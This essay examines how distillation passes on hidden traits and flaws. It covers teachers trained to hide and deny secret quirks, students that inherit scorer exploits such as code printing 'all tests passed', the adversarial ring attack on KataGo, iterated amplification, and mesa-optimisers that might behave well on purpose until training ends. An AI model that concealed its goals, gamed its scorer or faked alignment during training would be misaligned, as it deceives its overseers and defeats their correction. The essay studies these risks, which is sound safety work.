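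The researchers tested the method on ten tasks, including summarising news and listing musical instruments. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from students trained on the other nine, then removed that direction from the student being tested. This suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of skill. But they tested only animal preferences, in one Qwen model trained with LoRA. They did not test backdoors, which the method may miss because it assumes that a trait appears in much the same way in every dataset.

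A teacher may also hide its trait when asked about it. Prasanna and colleagues tried to pass on the trait without the concealment. They used 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to have secret quirks, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny them. They distilled each one into the original Llama using general chat prompts. When questioned under the most direct system prompt, the teachers revealed their quirks in 22% of answers and the students in 65%.

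The student figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the point in each training run when the student revealed its quirk most often, although the researchers report that the result doesn't depend on this choice. Students of a teacher with no quirk rarely described one by chance. Removing training examples that showed the quirk made no significant difference, so most of the transfer was probably subliminal. As the theory predicts, transfer was much weaker in a smaller Llama with different weights, which revealed the quirks only 18% of the time.

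For some quirks, the rate rose early in training and then fell, as if the student learned the quirk first and the habit of hiding it later. A developer using this method would therefore need to question the student throughout training. The method also did poorly on teachers trained to conceal their quirks in a different way. Those teachers revealed their quirks in 0.3% of answers, and their students did so in only 7%.

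## Distilling a search process into a network that answers at once

In the experiments so far, the teacher was a model that wrote an answer to each prompt. A teacher can also be a search process, which generates many options at run time, compares them and chooses one. Search is slow and takes a lot of compute, so developers often train a network to output the search's choice immediately. The student's training data includes the choice but not the comparison behind it, much as a student trained only on answers gets none of its teacher's reasoning.

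### Turning visit counts into a training target

Board games offer the clearest examples, because the rules settle who won. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a method called expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The method repeats four steps:

1. The network plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
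2. From each position, a tree search simulates thousands of continuations, spending more of them on moves that have done well so far.
3. The network trains to predict how the search divided its simulations among the moves.
4. The improved network guides the next search.

If the search makes $n(s)$ simulations from position $s$ and $n(s,a)$ of them begin with move $a$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log p(a \mid s),$$

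where $p$ stands for the network's probabilities. This is the loss for logit distillation, with the search's visit shares in place of a teacher's probabilities. Anthony and colleagues also tried training on only the most visited move, which is closer to sequence distillation. Both networks predicted the search's move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was stronger by about 50 Elo points, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

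Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same idea in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a list of move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of the game's result. The loss is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

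Here $\pi$ holds the search's move probabilities, based on its visit counts, and $z$ is the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The search favours moves that have few visits, a high probability from the network and a high average value in the positions they lead to. The teacher is therefore the current network combined with lookahead, and the search uses the network's estimate $v$ to evaluate positions.

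Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the search runs 100 simulations. The evaluator badly overrates the positions that follow move B.

| Move | Real chance of winning | Evaluator's estimate | Network's probability before training | Visits | Push on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 15 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 75 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 10 | −0.10 |

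The push is the visit share minus the network's current probability. Before training, the move part of the loss is 1.17. Its lowest possible value is 0.73, which the network reaches when it plays B 75% of the time. The network has then learned its task perfectly, even though B is the worst move on the board.

### What the student does and does not receive

In this example, the student receives three numbers that summarise 100 simulations. The summary for a whole Hex position takes up well under a kilobyte, according to Anthony and colleagues. It leaves out the continuations the search examined and the estimates it compared, so the target contains no sign that the preference for B depends on a mistaken evaluation.

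The student may also apply the mistake more widely than the search did. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that what a search learns about one position doesn't carry over to others, while a network generalises. If the evaluator overrates B in a few positions, the student may prefer similar moves in positions that the evaluator would have judged correctly.

The student also loses the search's ability to catch errors at run time. Suppose a later position looks much like this one, except that B loses within two moves. A search that looks two moves ahead reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result instead of the evaluator, so it rejects B. The student doesn't search, so it may still play B. If a developer corrects the evaluator, the search improves immediately, but the student doesn't change until someone retrains it.

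AlphaZero's training can correct some of these errors, because $z$ comes from the rules of the game. If playing B loses games, the network's estimate for B falls and the next search visits it less. But B loses only if the opponent finds the right reply, and in self-play the opponent is the same program, so it may miss that reply too and the error may never lead to a loss. Silver and colleagues add random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search explores more, but this may not be enough for the search to find a long and unusual sequence of moves.

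### Picking the best of 64

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a common form of search for language models. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The scorer is usually another model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. It can have flaws; for example, it might give top marks to any program that prints "all tests passed".

Suppose the original model exploits such a flaw in 1% of its answers, and the scorer rates every exploit above every honest answer. The search picks an exploit whenever at least one of the 64 answers contains one, which happens with probability

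$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47.$$

A student that learns to imitate these picks exploits the flaw in 47% of its answers, in a single try and without any scorer. If the developer then picks the best of 64 answers from that student, the probability of an exploit is $1 - 0.99^{4096}$, which differs from 1 by about one part in a billion billion. In general, with a starting rate of $r_0$, the rate after $k$ rounds is

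$$r_k = 1 - (1 - r_0)^{n^k}.$$

| Exploits in the original model's answers | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.4% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 98.3% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 33.6% | Nearly 100% |

A flaw that appears once in 10,000 answers would escape most tests of the original model, and after one round it would still appear in fewer than one answer in 100. Choosing from fewer answers protects only temporarily if the developer repeats the process, because three rounds of picking the best of four have the same effect as one round of picking the best of 64 ($4^3 = 64$).

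Researchers have developed this kind of distillation because best-of-$n$ sampling takes a lot of compute. *BOND* (Sessa and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match the distribution of best-of-$n$ picks, so that users get a similar result from one sample. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes how developers can also repeat the process from an updated starting model. The update uses a moving average of earlier models, so the model would change more gradually from round to round than in the table.

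*BOND* also derives the exact probability that the search picks a given answer $y$. An equivalent form of its result is

$$P(y) = p_{\le}(y)^n - p_{<}(y)^n,$$

where $p_{<}(y)$ is the chance that a random answer scores worse than $y$, and $p_{\le}(y)$ is the chance that it scores no better. The formula applies to good and bad answers alike. Treating all the exploits as one answer with the highest score gives the 47% above.

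The result is different if some honest answers score higher than the exploits. When the highest-scoring 1% of answers are honest and the exploits come just below them, one round picks an exploit about 25% of the time ($0.99^{64} - 0.98^{64}$). A second round almost never does, because the student produces the top answers so often that at least one appears in nearly every batch. Repeated distillation therefore spreads whatever the scorer ranks highest. A scorer that is accurate on ordinary answers but wrong about a few extreme ones is more dangerous here than one with many errors in the middle of its range.

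The example also assumes that the flaw is equally easy to exploit on every prompt. If the flaw can't be exploited on half the prompts and the model exploits it 2% of the time on the rest, the original rate is still 1%. One round then raises it to 36%, and further rounds can't raise it above 50%. A real student also wouldn't match the picks perfectly. Both factors affect the size of the increase, but one round still makes the exploit far more common.

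A developer who discovers the flaw later can correct it more easily with search than with the student alone. If a corrected scorer ranks every exploit last, search picks an exploit only when all 64 answers contain one. This almost never happens, even when the answers come from the student that exploits the flaw 47% of the time. Without search, the student keeps exploiting the flaw at that rate. However, exploits this frequent are easy to find, provided the developer doesn't test the student with the flawed scorer.

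### KataGo's blind spot

The best evidence of an error shared by a search and a network trained on it comes from KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone can download. KataGo trains much as AlphaZero does, with one network output learning to match the search's choices and another learning to predict the winner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its weights.

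Their first adversary got KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The table gives this second adversary's results against KataGo without the fixed rule. A visit is one step of the search and usually adds one new position to the tree.

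| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary used only 600 visits and loses to amateurs. For most of a typical game, KataGo predicted with more than 99% confidence that it would win, and this confidence often collapsed just one move before the capture.

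Search didn't solve the problem, because it uses the same network to evaluate positions. If the network rates every position with a doomed ring as a win, comparing more of these positions doesn't help until the search reaches the capture. Training the network to match the search's choices then doesn't correct the error.

But search did help somewhat, since the fall from 100% to 72% is too large to be chance. The exact trend is uncertain because the last two rows differ by only five games out of 50. A developer who kept only the network would lose this partial protection, though few users could rely on ten million visits, which took more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

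KataGo's search and network developed together from a random start, and each shaped the other throughout. These results are therefore good evidence that repeated distillation can leave a serious error in both, but they can't show whether the error began in the search or in the network.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary beat two other strong programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from game records and beat a top KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. The researcher also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The programs were trained separately, so they probably didn't copy this error from each other, and something in their shared method or network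 design seems to produce it.

A comment on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, offers another explanation, that the capture may be too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This would explain why deeper search helps. It is also compatible with the account of a faulty evaluator, since a search relies on its evaluator most at the positions where it stops. But the capture can't always have been far away, because KataGo's confidence often stayed high until the move before it.

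### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games in positions where the ring attack was under way. The search found better moves in these positions, and the network learned to match them. The original adversary was soon winning almost no games. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired KataGo, and it began winning again, taking almost half its games with a slightly different ring attack.

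In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried stronger repairs. In one repair, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained after each repair. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*.

| Repaired network | KataGo's visits per move | Won by a new adversary (%) |
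|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds, with a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the repairs, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. Every row shows that KataGo learned to resist particular versions of the attack without learning the general danger. To a human player, the new rings differ only slightly and are just as easy to handle. But the repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary in the last row needed much more training as KataGo's search increased, and it won less often.

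Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, with a vision transformer. The ring attack beat this network too, so the convolutional design is not the cause. They suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore positions that neither side would choose. This fits the limit on how well AlphaZero can correct itself through game results.

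*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post, asks whether KataGo nearly understands these positions and has one or two bugs, or has so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. The repairs suggest something in between. Most of the reliable attacks still involve a ring, which points to one broad weakness, but several attempts had failed to fix it. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

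The weakness may persist. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* reported that the Chinese champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers that the top Go programs lose to players who pretend to be hopeless, even when the program gets a nine-stone head start. The report doesn't name the version or give any game records, so it's weak evidence about current programs.

### Amplification with a person in charge

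Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using a similar cycle to build powerful AI systems that keep to human values. The method, iterated distillation and amplification, begins with an assistant trained to imitate a person. In the amplification step, the person tackles harder problems by dividing them among many copies of the assistant. In the distillation step, a new assistant learns to give the team's answer at once. Copies of the new assistant then join the person for the next round.

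Christiano compares amplification to the search in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, but accepts that a search for the best way to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned. In his method, a person directs copies of the model, and each copy handles a small task roughly as a human assistant would. The strongest argument for the method is that no step has to optimize hard for a flawed score, so the student has no ways of gaming the score to copy. The student can still become far more capable than the person, because each round starts with better assistants.

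For this to work, both steps have to preserve alignment every time. A simple calculation shows why. Let $e_t$ be the share of bad answers the assistant gives after round $t$, and suppose this share is small. If amplification multiplies it by $a$ and distillation adds new errors at a rate $d$, then

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d.$$

If the person catches half of the errors ($a = 0.5$) and each round of distillation adds one percentage point, the error rate never rises above 2%. If mistakes in the parts instead make the combined answer slightly less reliable than the parts ($a = 1.2$), the rate reaches 26% after ten rounds. Christiano's proposal therefore depends on whether a person with many assistants removes more errors than the team creates.

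AlphaZero has an advantage over iterated amplification because each game ends with a result that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A long policy recommendation has no comparable outside check on whether it was right. OpenAI notes that expert iteration strengthens an existing training signal, while iterated amplification has to build one from smaller tasks.

KataGo is a warning for iterated amplification, because its errors survived many rounds of search and distillation even though the final result of each game was reliable. No person supervised KataGo's training. A supervisor might have caught the error early, since amateur players easily see the danger to a ring of stones, but only by looking at the right positions, which seldom came up in KataGo's ordinary games. In iterated amplification, the person also sees mainly the assistants' answers to small questions, and a flaw might appear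 only when someone puts those answers together.

One commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that it is safe for a student to imitate the team, but unsafe for the team to reward the student for answers the team likes, since the student might learn to exploit the team's judgement. Best-of-$n$ distillation blurs this distinction. The student only imitates, but a scorer has already selected the answers it imitates. If the team writes many drafts and keeps those that look best, some may look best because they exploit the team's judgement, and the student can learn to do the same by imitating them.

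Critics have called safe distillation the hardest part of the plan. In 2017 Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work at perhaps as high as 50%. To make distillation safe, he has suggested adversarial training, formal verification and tools for inspecting networks. The repairs to KataGo tested adversarial training and gave only partial protection, even in a game with simple rules and a clear winner.

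### The case for removing the search

Some researchers see the loss of run-time search as an advantage. A student that only repeats learned responses can't look for new ones, which matters because a search with a flawed objective looks for whatever scores best, including options that nobody expected. The student's developers can use powerful optimisation during training and test the result before anyone depends on it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) connects this approach with Eric Drexler's proposal to build many limited AI services instead of one general agent. It adds that a system that isn't itself an optimiser may not pursue a flawed goal to a harmful extreme.

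The example with 64 answers shows how much this could help. Suppose that after the student is in use, a change in the world creates a new way to fool the scorer, and the underlying model would produce this exploit 1% of the time. A developer who still runs the search will get it in 47% of answers. The student's rate should stay near 1%, because it never trained on picks that contained the exploit. The student also takes less compute to test, since the search needs 64 answers for every one the student gives.

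Removing the search at run time protects against exploits it hasn't found yet, but the student keeps the ones the search found during training and can't reconsider them when circumstances change. In KataGo, removing the search made the program easier to beat, because the search was correcting some of the network's errors. Whether removing the search is safe therefore depends on where the flaw is. Searching harder at run time can make the behaviour worse if the scorer is wrong, but it can prevent some of the damage if the scorer is mostly right and the flaw is in the network's learned behaviour.

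A developer also can't rule out that a network without a search program still searches. Its layers might carry out something similar to search internally, and this possibility concerns Hubinger and colleagues most.

### A student with a goal of its own

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that lower the loss. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser. Training selects the network for its outputs, so the network's objective could differ from the one the developers intended.

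In their example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically in training. They behave differently only when the doors are blue and some other object is red. In the new maze, the agent that seeks red things would skilfully go to the wrong place, unlike an agent that fails to navigate at all.

Distillation could leave the same ambiguity. A student of a search is trained on the options the search chose, but not on the objective used to compare them, and many objectives could explain the same choices. If the student learned to run its own search, that search could optimize any of them. This would differ from an inherited exploit or blind spot, because the student's objective might be one that neither the original search nor its evaluator had.

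Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training might favour internal search. Suppose a network faces $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different response. Training has a total effort of $P$ to spend. Building a network that can apply effort $x$ to each situation at run time costs $f(x)$, and training divides what remains among the $N$ situations. The best amount of run-time effort is

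$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

For illustration, let $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so $x^* = N/2$. With two kinds of situation, the best $x$ is 1, which raises the total effort per situation only from 500 to 500.5. With 40, the best $x$ is 20, which raises the total from 25 to 35. Training can prepare a good response to each of a few situations, but when there are many, it is better for training to build something that can work out responses as needed.

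Go has far too many positions for a network to memorise, so this argument suggests that a student distilled from a Go search might gain from learning to look ahead. A network that has to answer at once has little time to search internally, so training may favour rules of thumb. But a student that works alone has more need to search internally than one with a search program attached.

Hubinger and colleagues also warn that if a network did search internally despite a limit on computing time, it could save time by aiming at something easy to measure instead of the developers' full objective. They compare this to evolution. People want food and avoid pain without calculating how each choice affects the number of their descendants, and these simpler aims can lead them away from what evolution selected for. Requiring immediate answers might therefore make internal search less likely, but its goals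 less reliable when it occurs.

An argument against giving this possibility much weight is that it rests on theory. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and said that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers. KataGo's failure can be explained without a hidden goal, because the network misjudges rings of stones. A student trained only to copy choices also has no obvious reason to acquire a goal if it can copy them through good habits alone.

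Good behaviour in training doesn't rule out the possibility, however, because the agents in the maze behave identically until the doors change colour. A sufficiently capable student with the wrong goal might even behave well on purpose until training ended. Hubinger and colleagues listed three conditions for this: the student's goal must extend beyond the current training step, the student must understand that training could change it, and it must expect that threat to end. They were unsure how likely these conditions were, and noted that plans such as iterated amplification are hard to judge without knowing when training produces systems with goals of their own.
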